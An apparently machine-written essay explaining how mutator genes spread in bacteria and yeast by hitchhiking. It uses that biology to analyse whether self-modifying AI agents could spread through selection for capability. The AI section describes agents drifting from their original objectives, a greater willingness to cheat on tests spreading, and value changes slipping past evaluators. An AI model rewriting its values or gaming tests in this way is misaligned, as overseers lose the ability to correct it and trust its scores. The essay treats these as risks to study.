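# Indirect selection for self-modification in AI agents, compared with mutator genes in microbes

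## How can a gene that only raises the mutation rate spread by natural selection?

A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate across the whole genome. Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, note that biologists have found mutators in bacteria, viruses and disease-causing fungi, suspect them in many cancers, and have repeatedly watched them take over laboratory populations of microbes. These takeovers need explaining because a higher mutation rate usually doesn't help the cell that has it, and most mutations that have an effect are harmful. The accepted explanation is that a mutator spreads along with the few helpful mutations it causes.

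Some AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, can now rewrite their own code and instructions. A tendency to self-modify might spread among them much as mutator genes spread among microbes. An agent that rewrites itself often could find more improvements than one that seldom does. If people or other programs then copy the better agent, the copies would inherit its tendency to rewrite itself, along with any unintended changes in what it pursues or refuses to do. Whether this can happen depends on several conditions, which the biology of mutators helps to identify.

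### A bacterium with a broken repair gene

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two. A mutation is a change in the DNA that the cell fails to correct and passes to its descendants. Mutations are rare because cells check their copying more than once. According to a lecture by Sniegowski (2017), the enzyme that builds the new strand typically gets about one DNA letter in 100,000 wrong, proofreading cuts this to one in ten million, and repair after copying cuts it to one in a billion. A cell without the final repair step should therefore mutate about a hundred times as fast as its neighbours.

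A very small change can do this kind of damage. One of the genes involved in the repair step is *mutL*. Sniegowski and Gerrish (2008), in *Evolution of the genomic mutation rate*, describe two bacterial populations in which the MutL protein had gained or lost two amino acids, its building blocks. Either change was enough to make the cells mutators. The working and broken versions of the gene are called alleles. Breaking a gene is easier than improving it, which the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* gives as one reason why mutators arise more often than antimutators, the gene variants that lower the mutation rate.

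The fitness of a cell is the number of surviving offspring it can expect, relative to the cells around it. In asexual reproduction, each offspring inherits the whole genome of its one parent. Two mutations in the same cell therefore stay together throughout its lineage (the cell and all its descendants). Linkage is this tendency of heritable features to be passed on together. An allele has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

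### How the broken gene takes over

Suppose ten million bacteria find themselves in a new environment, where one rare mutation would let a cell grow faster. One cell in a thousand has a broken DNA repair gene and mutates a hundred times as fast as the rest. These mutators produce about 9% of the population's new mutations. Most of these mutations have no effect or are harmful, so at first the mutators become slightly rarer.

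Eventually the helpful mutation appears in some cell, and the chance that this cell is a mutator is about one in eleven. If it is, its descendants inherit both the helpful mutation and the broken gene, and they outgrow all the other cells. Asexual reproduction does not separate the two, so both spread to the whole population, which ends up with a high mutation rate. The broken gene has spread by hitchhiking, which means it became more common because its carriers also inherited a different variant that selection favoured.

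In the other ten cases out of eleven, a normal cell gets the helpful mutation first and its descendants drive the mutators out. The mutators' one-in-eleven chance of winning is still far better than the one-in-a-thousand chance that an allele with no effect would have from the same starting frequency. This calculation leaves out harmful mutations, which lower the mutators' chances somewhat.

Raynes and Weinreich simulated competition between mutators and non-mutators, with harmful mutations included. Each population held ten million cells, harmful mutations were a hundred times as common as helpful ones, and each mutation raised or lowered fitness by 10% of its starting value. A single mutator took over about once in 1,800 attempts, compared with once in ten million for an allele with no effect. Averaged over many runs, the mutators' share of the population fell at first because of harmful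 mutations, then rose above its starting level. So selection can favour a mutator even though almost every new mutator dies out.

Atwood and colleagues found in 1951 that when two bacterial strains compete, the more numerous strain has an advantage because it is more likely to produce the next helpful mutation. Chao and Cox (1983), in *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli*, drew on this work and saw that a higher mutation rate could give a strain the same advantage. In their cultures, mutators won because of the mutations they generated, not because they grew faster.

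### Where the idea came from

In 1937, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, since most of the mutations he could see in fruit flies were harmful. According to *The mutation rate as an evolving trait* (Zhang, 2023), Sturtevant suspected that the nature of genes made a rate of zero impossible. He also proposed a trade-off in which harmful mutations push the rate down and the need for helpful ones pushes it up.

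Kimura (1967), in *On the evolutionary adjustment of spontaneous mutation rates*, estimated how strongly selection acts against a gene variant that raises the mutation rate in a sexual population. If the variant adds one mutation per 100,000 copies at each of 10,000 other genes, and each mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by 5%, Kimura found that the variant has a disadvantage of about 1% per generation, which is fairly strong selection. Kimura attributed selection for higher mutation rates to competition between whole groups. A species with too few mutations fails to keep up with changes in its environment or with its rivals, and eventually dies out. In 1970, Egbert Leigh calculated that, under the simplest kind of environmental change, the best mutation rate equals the rate at which the environment changes.

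An optimum of this kind describes what would serve a population, but a mutator can spread by hitchhiking without serving the population. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Richard Lenski proposed hitchhiking in 1997 to explain a jump in the mutation rate in three of their twelve *E. coli* populations. On their account, adaptation drives the change in mutation rate, rather than the reverse, which makes the rate, in the words of the University of New Mexico page, "an evolutionary after-thought". A mutator benefits as soon as the helpful mutation arrives, while harmful mutations build up slowly. The spread of a mutator is therefore no evidence that a high mutation rate is good for the population in the long run. Likewise, if self-rewriting became common among AI agents, that alone would not show that it was useful or safe.

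### Direct and indirect selection

Population geneticists separate two ways in which selection can act on an allele. As *Wanted*, a 2026 paper on population genetics, explains them, direct selection acts through the allele's own effect on its carriers, and indirect selection acts through the allele's statistical association with other alleles that affect fitness. Sniegowski and Gerrish spell out how to tell these apart, and how to tell both from chance:

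- Under direct selection, the mutator should beat a strain that is identical in every other respect.
- Under chance alone, its share should rise very slowly and unsteadily.
- Under hitchhiking, the fitness gained while the mutator spreads should exceed any advantage that the mutator allele has by itself.

Researchers could ask the same questions about a population of AI agents. If developers choose self-rewriting agents because they want agents that improve themselves, they are selecting directly for self-rewriting. Selection is indirect only if they choose agents for their results and self-rewriting spreads as a side effect.

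Indirect selection depends on linkage, which recombination breaks. Recombination is any process, such as sex, that combines features from different lineages in one descendant. According to *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, recombination in sexual populations should gradually separate the mutator from its helpful mutations, after which the mutator declines because of the harmful ones it keeps causing. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans*, from September 2026, likewise treats a human mutator as only briefly linked to the mutations it causes, and predicts that selection will work against it.

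Tight linkage also harms the mutator, because it keeps the mutator together with the harmful mutations it causes. In the example above, Kimura's formula gives a disadvantage of roughly 10% instead of 1% once recombination stops. To spread in an asexual population, a mutator needs to produce helpful mutations soon enough, and with large enough benefits, to outweigh that disadvantage.

### The argument for AI agents

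Applying this to AI requires three more terms. An agent's self-modification propensity is how often and how extensively it rewrites its own code, instructions, memory or weights when it can. A capability gain is a change that makes the agent better at the tasks on which people or programs select it. A value change alters what the agent pursues or refuses to do, rather than how well it does things. The argument that selection for capability could spread both self-modification and value changes rests on five conditions.

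1. Agents differ in self-modification propensity, and their copies inherit the difference. The inheritance need not run through genes. In the simulations of *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution*, hitchhiking also occurred when cells passed on a high mutation rate by non-genetic means, provided that they seldom switched back to the low one. An instruction in an agent's prompt could play this part, if copies keep it faithfully.

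2. More rewriting finds more capability gains. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) measured the effect of individual edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents modify their own code and keep successful versions for later generations. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 programming tasks and broke about 6. Gains do turn up, at nearly the same rate as losses. That an agent with a stronger inherited tendency to rewrite would find more of them is an inference from such figures. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, support it with a mathematical model in which generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, though by less when the problem is hard.

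3. A capability gain stays in the lineage that found it. Bacterial mutators depend on the same thing: *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* names the absence of gene transfer between lineages as a requirement for their success, along with the availability of large gains. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* estimated that a child agent keeps about 65% of a difference in its parent's score, so gains do pass down a lineage. They can also pass across. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) includes a step that compares agents from different lineages. When one agent solves a task that another failed, the differences between their code guide the second agent's next rewrite. This is a form of recombination, and it would let an agent that rarely rewrites itself profit from the discoveries of one that often does.

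4. The same rewriting also changes values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent which edits its own system prompt (its standing instructions) or retrains its own weights may drift from its original objective. It offers this as a risk and reports no measurement of it.

5. Selection does not remove the value changes. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a related failure, in which evaluators select on a visible signal of good values that matches the true values only imperfectly. In its runs with mutation, raising the selection pressure fifteenfold lowered the average true value from −0.058 to −0.083 on the model's own scale. The decline is small, and it comes from simulated beliefs and not from working agents. Lo and Zhao reach a compatible result by theory: when the evaluation aims at the wrong target, extra search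 brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves.

A renewed search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that tests the whole argument in AI agents, though this single search may have missed a test that uses other vocabulary. Each available measurement covers only one condition, and the measurements come from different systems, so the chain from the first condition to the fifth remains an inference.

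### Two passengers

A passenger change is a heritable change that spreads only because it arose in the same lineage as a favoured one. In the argument about AI, self-modification propensity and value changes could both be passengers, but they correspond to different things in a bacterium. Self-modification propensity corresponds to the mutator allele, and value changes correspond to the other mutations that the allele causes along with the helpful one. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, note that a raised mutation rate makes rare helpful variants more likely but also lets neutral and harmful ones accumulate. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* inferred that mutators living in the guts of mice had accumulated many neutral or very slightly harmful mutations,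 most of which selection had barely acted on. Selection would likewise barely act on a value change that makes no difference to an agent's test scores.

The propensity to self-modify and a change in values could each spread without the other. The propensity needs only the first three conditions. If agents rewrote their search tools and test-running code but nothing that governs their aims, frequent rewriters could take over with their values intact. The same would be true if evaluators caught every value change and discarded the agents that had it.

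Value changes can spread even when all agents rewrite themselves equally often, so that selection cannot favor a greater tendency to do so. A single rewrite that brings both a large capability gain and a value change is enough, as long as the gain stays in its lineage and nobody selects against the value change. A human engineer's update could combine the two in the same way. If developers switched off self-rewriting after a successful run, the descendants would keep the altered values even though they no longer rewrote themselves.

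Some value changes would spread by direct selection rather than by hitchhiking. A greater willingness to cheat on tests, for example, could raise an agent's score by itself, and the comparison with mutators would then add nothing to the explanation. To show hitchhiking, an experiment would have to track rewriting, capability and values separately in each lineage, and check whether the rewriting or the value change raises the score without the capability gain.

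## What have experiments with bacteria and yeast shown?

In the 1970s, several groups found that strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with high mutation rates, called mutators, tend to beat normal strains in long competitions. Nobody could yet tell whether the mutators won because they acquired helpful mutations or simply because they grew faster. Chao and Cox designed their 1983 experiment to separate the two explanations.

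### Mutators against normal cells

Chao and Cox mixed normal cells with mutators, whose copy of the gene *mutT* was broken. The gene normally helps to remove a damaged DNA building block. The strains also carried different markers so that each could be counted. The mixtures grew in eleven chemostats, vessels into which fresh food flows as steadily as old culture drains out. Each held about 12 billion cells, which divided every 2.4 hours. The starting mixtures ranged from roughly equal numbers to about one mutator per million normal cells.

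In vessels where the mutators started above about 7 per 100,000 normal cells, their ratio to normal cells hardly changed for some 60 generations, and then they began to outgrow the normal cells by about 16% per generation. In the four vessels where they started below that level, the normal cells took over after a delay of roughly 85 generations. If the broken gene itself had made cells grow faster, the mutators would have increased from the start. Chao and Cox estimated the gene's direct effect as a loss of about 0.2% per generation, too small for their methods to distinguish from zero.

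The delay is the time that the descendants of a few improved cells need to take over their own strain. Chao and Cox calculated from its length that about one mutator in 300,000 already carried a growth-improving mutation at the start, compared with one normal cell in 50 million. The improved cells of both strains were about equally fit, so improvements were more common among the mutators but no larger.

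Chao and Cox concluded that mutators lose their advantage when there are too few of them to include a cell with a beneficial mutation. Raynes and Weinreich instead attribute this threshold to testing too few cultures. A very rare mutator wins so seldom that it would probably lose in all four cultures of an experiment, even if selection favours mutators on average.

Mutators have also outcompeted normal cells in later experiments. In *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, cells without the repair gene *mutS* were mixed with an equal number of normal cells and displaced them within about 200 generations in all four cultures. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, *mutS* mutators exposed to 5% ethanol took over within one growth cycle at every starting ratio.

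In all these contests, however, the experimenters added the mutators themselves. According to *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, strong mutators should be very rare in natural populations, so contests that start with many of them can overstate their chances. Chao and Cox cited two surveys of natural bacteria, which found 4 mutators among 110 samples and 1 among 408.

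### Mutators that arose unaided

In 1988 Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) by founding twelve asexual populations from a single *E. coli* strain, without adding any mutators. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh glucose medium. About every 500 generations it freezes samples that researchers can later revive.

Three of the twelve populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the normal rate within 10,000 generations. Sniegowski (2017), in *Evolving Evolvability*, dates these changes to around generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve had become mutators.

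The LTEE paper *Changing Mutation Rates* uses a rough calculation to explain why this happened so often. New mutations keep breaking repair genes, so each population always contains a few mutators, perhaps 0.05% of its cells. As a group, they have about a 5% chance of producing the winning mutation in each round of adaptation. Over 14 rounds, they will probably produce it at least once. After that they are hard to displace, because they also produce nearly all the later improvements.

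According to the same source, being a mutator lowers fitness by only about 1% in these populations. *E. coli* normally makes so few copying errors that, even at a mutator's higher error rate, most offspring carry no new mutation.

### Hitchhiking or a direct advantage?

To test whether hitchhiking explained the mutators in the LTEE, Shaver and colleagues compared the mutators' spread with changes in fitness. They reported in 2002 that the mutators in the first three populations had spread too fast for chance to explain. In two of these populations, fitness rose sharply as the mutator spread, as expected from hitchhiking. In the third, the fitness of the population as a whole rose little, but that of the mutator cells rose substantially as they approached fixation.

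Timing alone cannot separate the effect of the mutator allele from the effects of other mutations in the same genome. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* describes an experiment that separated them by rebuilding genomes from another *E. coli* population. In that population, five mutations, including one that disabled the repair gene *mutH*, had become common together by about generation 5,800. The researchers added each mutation separately to a cell that had none of the five, and removed each separately from a cell that had all five. Growth measurements on the ten resulting strains indicated that the *mutH* mutation had hitchhiked on at least one of the other four.

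Experiments in mice support the same conclusion. Giraud and colleagues reported in 2001 that a high mutation rate at first helped *E. coli* to colonise the mouse gut, because it sped up adaptation. The benefit disappeared once the bacteria had adapted, whereas a direct advantage should have lasted. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* reports that mutators arose spontaneously in one of four mice during a 190-day experiment. The mutator allele was harmful by itself, so hitchhiking is the most likely explanation.

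### When more mutation did not help

A mutator can take over a population without making it adapt any faster. Shaver and colleagues found little evidence that high mutation rates had sped up adaptation in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE). In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, *E. coli* that mutated about 140 times as fast as normal did not gain fitness any faster over 900 days.

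*Diminishing returns from mutation supply rate in asexual populations* (de Visser, Zeyl and colleagues, 1999) reports that adaptation in *E. coli* cultures sped up in proportion to the supply of mutations only if the population was small or already well adapted. A large population in a new environment produces several helpful mutations at about the same time. Without recombination, cells that carry different ones compete, and most of the improvements are lost. More mutations then add to the competition, but a mutator can still win.

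Microbes with very high mutation rates do worse than those with moderately high ones. *Optimization of DNA polymerase mutation rates during bacterial evolution* describes a competition among 66 strains of *E. coli* with different versions of an enzyme that copies DNA. Their error rates ranged from a thousandth of the normal rate to a thousand times it. After 350 generations, in six replicate cultures and two environments, strains with 10 to 47 times the normal rate dominated. The researchers could no longer detect the strains with higher rates, the normal strain, or the antimutators, whose rates were below normal. Sprouffske and colleagues found a similar pattern over 3,000 generations. Modest increases in the mutation rate helped adaptation, while the highest rates slowed it, and those rates later fell.

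In yeast, the outcome also depends on how many copies of each gene a cell has. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* tracked mutators that lacked the repair gene *MSH2*. Among asexual cells with two copies of each gene, the mutators became more common in every population, and in some they had almost replaced the other cells after 150 generations. Among asexual cells with one copy of each gene, they declined, as they did in sexual populations. According to *Evolutionary Significance of Fungal Hypermutators*, a likely reason is that a second copy of a gene can mask a harmful mutation in the first.

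Population size also affects whether selection favours mutators. Raynes and colleagues reported in 2018 that selection favoured a yeast mutator in large cultures but worked against it in small ones. In a small culture, harmful mutations usually cause the mutators to decline before a helpful mutation appears.

Mutators differ in the kinds of mutation they cause. A broken *mutT* gene mainly causes one type of change in the DNA letters, and a broken *mutY* gene causes another. In *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, researchers grew both kinds of mutator and normal *E. coli* on antibiotics, then measured how fast the resistant cells grew. On rifampicin, the resistant cells from *mutY* mutators were fitter than those from the normal strain, and those from *mutT* mutators were less fit. On streptomycin, the *mutT* mutators produced fitter resistant cells than the normal strain,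 and the *mutY* mutators produced less fit ones.

Unlike the mutators Chao and Cox studied, these mutators differed from normal cells in the quality of their helpful mutations as well as the number. In the researchers' simulations, mutators took over in 0.6% of runs when the helpful mutation was equally valuable in both strains, and in 12.2% when it was 1.8 times as valuable to the mutators.

### After a mutator takes over

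A population of mutators can evolve an even higher mutation rate. To test this, Sniegowski's group engineered *E. coli* strains with one repair defect (single mutators) or two (double mutators). According to Sniegowski's second lecture of 2017, the single mutators mutated 100 times as fast as normal and the double mutators 4,500 times as fast. The double mutators suffered an estimated 0.9 harmful mutations per cell per generation, compared with 0.02 for the single mutators. The two strains then competed through repeated exposures to antibiotics. *Competition between high- and higher-mutating strains of Escherichia coli* (Gentile et al., 2011) reports that double mutators could displace a population made up entirely of single mutators.

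Mutators can also acquire a second DNA repair defect without engineering. *Evolutionary Instability Of Genomic Mutation Rate*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, describes two populations of *mutL* mutators that were exposed to three antibiotics in turn. The same small insertion in *mutT* appeared in both and probably reached fixation, raising the mutation rate further. In *Ex Uno Plures*, one bacterial lineage with a *mutY* defect acquired a defect in another repair gene, and its mutation rate rose by almost another factor of ten.

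Under gentler conditions, the mutation rate can rise or fall. The dissertation also describes 30 populations of *mutS* mutators grown on limited glucose for 900 generations. Among the cells sampled at the end, 9% had a higher mutation rate than their ancestor, 23% had a lower one, and the rest had not changed. All had gained fitness, but their fitness was unrelated to their mutation rate. *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli* (Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski, 2017) also reports changes in both directions in very small populations, where selection is weak.

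The six mutator populations in the LTEE later diverged from one another. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) traced their histories in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* by analysing DNA from the frozen samples.

| Population | Main defective gene | Generation when the defect appeared | Later mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | 2,250 | Returned to about the ancestral level |
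| Ara+3 | *mutS* | 2,750 | Fell |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | 4,750 | Fell |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | 7,250 | No clear fall |
| Ara−1 | *mutT* | 26,250 | Fell by about half in two lineages |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | 34,750 | No clear fall |

Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, studied Ara−1, whose mutation rate had risen about 150-fold because of the *mutT* defect. Two lineages later acquired separate *mutY* mutations, each of which cut the rate by 40 to 60%. Mike Wiser, a co-author, dates the rise of the mutators to between 20,000 and 24,000 generations and the two reductions to between 25,000 and 33,000. Maddamsetti and Grant date the rise slightly later.

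The mutation rate fell because the population was running out of large improvements. In the LTEE, halving the rate spared a cell a fitness loss of about 0.5%, which was by then comparable to the gain from other available mutations. A cell that halves its rate still produces about 50 times as many helpful mutations as one that returns to the ancestral rate, which may be why the rate fell in steps.

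Populations rarely return to the ancestral mutation rate, because a broken gene is hard to repair by chance. But the defect in Ara−2 was an extra copy of a short repeated stretch of DNA, and cells gain and lose such copies fairly easily. The cells that lost the extra copy had taken over by generation 42,250.

Cells can also compensate for a defective repair gene. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, researchers kept *mutS* mutators for 1,500 generations and repeatedly found variants that mutated more than 35 times less often, although the gene was still defective. They suspect that the lower rate was a side effect of changes that raised fitness, such as producing fewer molecules that damage DNA. If so, an antimutator can spread through direct selection on its other effects.

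### The mutations that stay

A lower mutation rate reduces the number of new mutations but does not undo those already present. Maddamsetti and Grant describe large numbers of nearly neutral passenger mutations spreading with a few helpful ones in the mutator populations. In Ara−3, more than 100 mutations reached fixation together at around generation 45,000. Ara−2 had gathered mutations at a higher rate for much of the 40,000 generations before it recovered its normal rate, and restoring *mutL* did not reverse them.

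Lenski, Winkworth and Riley (2003), in *Rates of DNA Sequence Evolution in Experimental Populations of Escherichia coli*, sequenced parts of 36 genes and extrapolated to the whole genome. They estimated that over 20,000 generations, a mutator population accumulated about 250 silent mutations, which do not alter any protein, while a population with a normal mutation rate accumulated about three.

Other passenger mutations do damage that goes unnoticed until conditions change. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation*, Leiby and Marx (2014) tested how well the LTEE bacteria grew on other foods after 50,000 generations on glucose. Populations with higher mutation rates had lost significantly more of their ability to grow on these foods. Leiby and Marx concluded that most of the losses came from mutations that disabled unused genes rather than from trade-offs with better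 growth on glucose.

In *The population genetics of ecological specialization*, Cooper and Lenski (2000) found no significant difference between mutator and other populations after 20,000 generations. The damage may have needed more time to build up, though Leiby and Marx also measured growth more directly. Giraud and colleagues saw a similar effect in mice, where mutators accumulated mutations that were harmless in the gut but often harmful elsewhere. These hidden losses are the closest bacterial parallel to value changes in AI agents that capability tests would miss.

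In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) grew 96 yeast lines without the repair gene *MSH2* for about 1,500 generations. They repeatedly restarted each line from a single cell so that selection could remove few mutations. The lines gathered an average of 879 mutations each, and their growth slowed by 41%. Liu and Zhang then restored *MSH2* and compared the mutation rates of 44 lines with that of the original strain, which also had a working copy of the gene. Nineteen lines mutated significantly faster than the original and thirteen significantly slower, so mutations gathered while the gene was missing had changed the mutation rate in these lines even after the gene was restored.

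## When does selection raise the rate of change, and when does it lower it?

Whether a mutator's helpful mutations outweigh its harmful ones in an asexual population depends largely on five quantities:

- *N* is the number of individuals in the population.
- *D* is the number of new harmful mutations per normal cell per generation.
- *B* is the number of new helpful mutations per normal cell per generation.
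- *R* is the factor by which the mutator raises both rates.
- *s* is the advantage from one helpful mutation, so that *s* = 0.1 means 10% more surviving offspring.

### The cost and the benefit

Harmful mutations arise in a mutator at a rate of *R* × *D*, compared with *D* in a normal cell. Without recombination, a lineage that picks up a harmful mutation will usually lose to lineages that have none. The mutator therefore carries an extra mutation load of

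(*R* − 1) × *D* per generation.

*Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size* (Raynes, Wylie and colleagues, 2018) uses values typical of microbes: *D* = 0.0001, *B* = 0.000001, *R* = 100 and *s* = 0.1. These values give a load of about 1% per generation.

The formula leaves out how severe the harmful mutations are. A mild one does less damage to each descendant but stays in the population longer, so the total harm is about the same. Jiang, Mu and colleagues (2010), in *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, saw this in simulated contests between ten groups with different mutation rates, where changing the severity of the harmful mutations hardly affected which rate won. Raising the average benefit of a helpful mutation from 0.5% to 3% raised the winning rate tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05 mutations per genome per generation. They concluded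 that helpful mutations matter more than harmful ones. But at least 90% of the mutations in these runs were harmful, so the runs tested the severity of harmful mutations much more than their frequency.

A mutator produces (*R* − 1) × *B* more helpful mutations per generation than a normal cell. With the values above, one mutator in 10,000 gains a helpful mutation each generation, compared with one normal cell in a million.

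Most helpful mutations vanish soon after they arise. A cell with a 10% advantage leaves 1.1 surviving offspring on average, but about one time in three it leaves none. Let *p* be the chance that its lineage survives these early accidents. The lineage dies out only if the lineage of every offspring dies out. If the number of offspring varies at random around 1 + *s*, in what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, then

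1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*).

For a small advantage, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*. *Speed of evolution in large asexual populations with diminishing returns* (2012) confirmed this value with 100 million simulated runs in populations of ten million. By this approximation, a mutation with a 10% advantage survives about 20% of the time, while a more exact formula gives 18%.

### When selection favours a rare mutator

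A gene with no effect on fitness has a 1-in-*N* chance of spreading to all *N* individuals, so on average one copy leaves one copy in the long run. Wylie, Ghim and colleagues (2008), in *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*, compare a mutator with this standard. A helpful mutation that survives turns one mutator into *N*. A harmful mutation removes one individual, whose lineage would almost certainly have died out anyway. Selection favours the mutator if

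*N* × *p* × *B* > *D*.

Selection can thus favour a mutator even when harmful mutations greatly outnumber helpful ones. The factor *R* multiplies both sides and cancels out, so within limits, whether selection favours a higher mutation rate depends on the population and its environment rather than on the strength of the particular mutator.

Wylie and colleagues tested this with simulated genomes made of 0s and 1s. Each 1 raised an individual's growth, so a mutation from 0 to 1 was helpful and the reverse was harmful. With 5,000 individuals and an advantage of 1/120 per helpful mutation, the theory predicts a threshold at which about 2.3% of mutations are helpful, and the simulations closely matched this prediction.

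Above the threshold, a mutator spreads as if it had a small direct advantage of its own. Wylie and colleagues found that this effective advantage depends on how high the mutator's rate is:

- At low rates, it grows with the square root of the mutation rate. Early accidents are then the main obstacle, because most mutator lineages die out before they find anything helpful.
- At higher rates, it levels off at about (*B*/*D*) × *s*, because the load grows as fast as the supply of helpful mutations. With 100 harmful mutations for every helpful one and *s* = 10%, the effective advantage is only 0.1%.
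- When the mutator's harmful mutation rate approaches *s*, the advantage collapses. A lineage with a helpful mutation then loses members to new harmful mutations as fast as it gains them by growing.

Wylie and colleagues also compared their theory with the first three mutator takeovers in the LTEE. Using estimates of how often mutations break a repair gene, they calculated that each new mutator had a chance of 8 to 79 in 100 million of taking over, which is 5 to 50 times the chance for a neutral gene. The theory predicts about 2 in 100 million. They consider this reasonable agreement, although it is below the entire estimated range and barely above the neutral value.

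With the same estimates, *N* × *p* × *B* exceeded *D* by only about 10%. Wylie and colleagues suggested that the product fell below *D* as large improvements became scarcer, which would explain why no more mutators took over during the next 25,000 generations. Maddamsetti and Grant have since dated another mutator in the experiment to around generation 26,250, so that explanation is at best incomplete.

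### Competition from normal cells

The bacterial example at the start gave mutators a one-in-eleven chance because it assumed that the first helpful mutation settles the contest at once. If mutators make up a share *x* of the population, that assumption gives them a chance of

*Rx* / (*Rx* + 1 − *x*).

This formula does not include the population size, *N*. In simulations by Wylie and colleagues, however, mutators that started with the same share of the population did better in larger populations, and helpful mutations in normal cells usually did the mutators little harm.

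The likely reason is that a rival's helpful mutation usually spreads too late to affect whether the mutator lineage survives. A helpful mutation takes roughly ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to spread, or about 140 generations for ten million cells (*N*) and a 10% advantage (*s*). A single mutator lineage that dies out by chance typically does so within about ln(*N*) generations, which here is 16. The one-in-eleven formula becomes more accurate when helpful mutations are so valuable that they spread almost immediately.

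### Why being rare does not lower each mutator's chance

If *p*₁ is the chance that a single mutator takes over, and each of *n* mutators has that same chance independently, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*.

Raynes and Weinreich tested this formula at starting frequencies spanning four orders of magnitude, using the chance of 1 in 1,800 that they had measured for single mutators. The formula matched the results at every frequency, so each mutator's chance did not depend on how many other mutators were present.

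By this formula, 100 mutators in a population of ten million have about a 5% chance of success, 1,800 have a 63% chance, and 10,000 have a chance above 99%. The chance rises smoothly, so the threshold Chao and Cox reported would result from running too few cultures.

Raynes and Weinreich checked this explanation with two other kinds of gene. A gene with a constant 1% advantage produced the same apparent threshold in single runs, but the threshold disappeared when they averaged many runs. They also simulated a gene that was harmful when rare and helpful once more than a fifth of the population carried it. The threshold for that gene remained in the averages, as expected when selection really depends on frequency.

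If the same mathematics applied to AI agents, self-rewriting agents would be less likely to take over any one population when they were rare, but their rarity would not make selection work against them. Given enough separate populations, they would take over some of them.

### Why population size can reverse the direction of selection

Genetic drift, the chance fluctuation in how common a gene is, has a larger influence on which genes spread in a small population. Drift weakens selection for a gene with a direct advantage but does not reverse it, whereas selection on a mutator can change direction.

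Raynes and colleagues show why by adding together the two ways in which a mutator can take over. It can spread by drift in spite of its load, or it can hitchhike. To hitchhike, its lineage has to acquire a helpful mutation before a harmful one, which has a probability of about *B*/*D*, and the helpful mutation then has to spread. Selection favours the mutator only above a critical population size of about

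*D* / (*B* × *p*).

With their values, this is about 550 cells. The table shows their approximation at four population sizes. A value of 1 means the gene does as well as one with no effect on fitness.

| Population size | Mutator | Gene with a direct 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 181 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1,813 |

In a population of 100, helpful mutations are too rare to help the mutator much, but its 1% load is still large enough to hold it back. In a population of 10, drift is so strong that the load hardly matters. Raynes and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a million simulated runs at each size. They also confirmed it in yeast, where mutators won 162 of 276 contests in large cultures and 53 of 273 in small ones.

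One suggestion is that this may explain why mutators are common in laboratories and rare in nature. A species may have an enormous total population, but if it lives in small, separate groups, selection within each group can work against mutators. Enough migration between the groups can restore the mutators' advantage.

### When many improvements compete

The formulas above work best when helpful mutations spread one at a time. A population of ten million cells with *B* = 0.000001 produces about ten helpful mutations per generation, and about two of them avoid dying out by chance while still rare. With so many improved lineages competing, one more improvement is seldom enough for a lineage to take over the population.

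Theory for such populations uses two further quantities. Let *T* be the average number of generations between one successful improvement and the next, and let *q* be the number of further improvements that a leading lineage needs before it has won. In each round, a mutator is *R* times as likely as a normal lineage to find the next improvement, but its load shrinks it while it waits. Its chance of taking over, relative to a neutral gene, is roughly

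(*R* × e^(−(*R* − 1)*DT*))^*q*.

Suppose that *R* = 10 and *q* = 2. Without load, the mutator would do 100 times as well as a neutral gene. Let *DT* be the expected number of harmful mutations per round in a normal lineage. If *DT* is 0.1, the mutator does about 17 times as well as a neutral gene. If *DT* is 0.5, it does only about a hundredth as well. Competition magnifies both the benefit and the harm because the lineage has to get through several rounds.

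The simulations by Raynes and Weinreich are consistent with this. A mutator with *R* = 100 did about 5,600 times as well as a neutral gene. It could have done at most 100 times as well if a single improvement had decided each contest. If rival improvements had made no difference, the formula of Raynes and colleagues would have given about 18,000 times.

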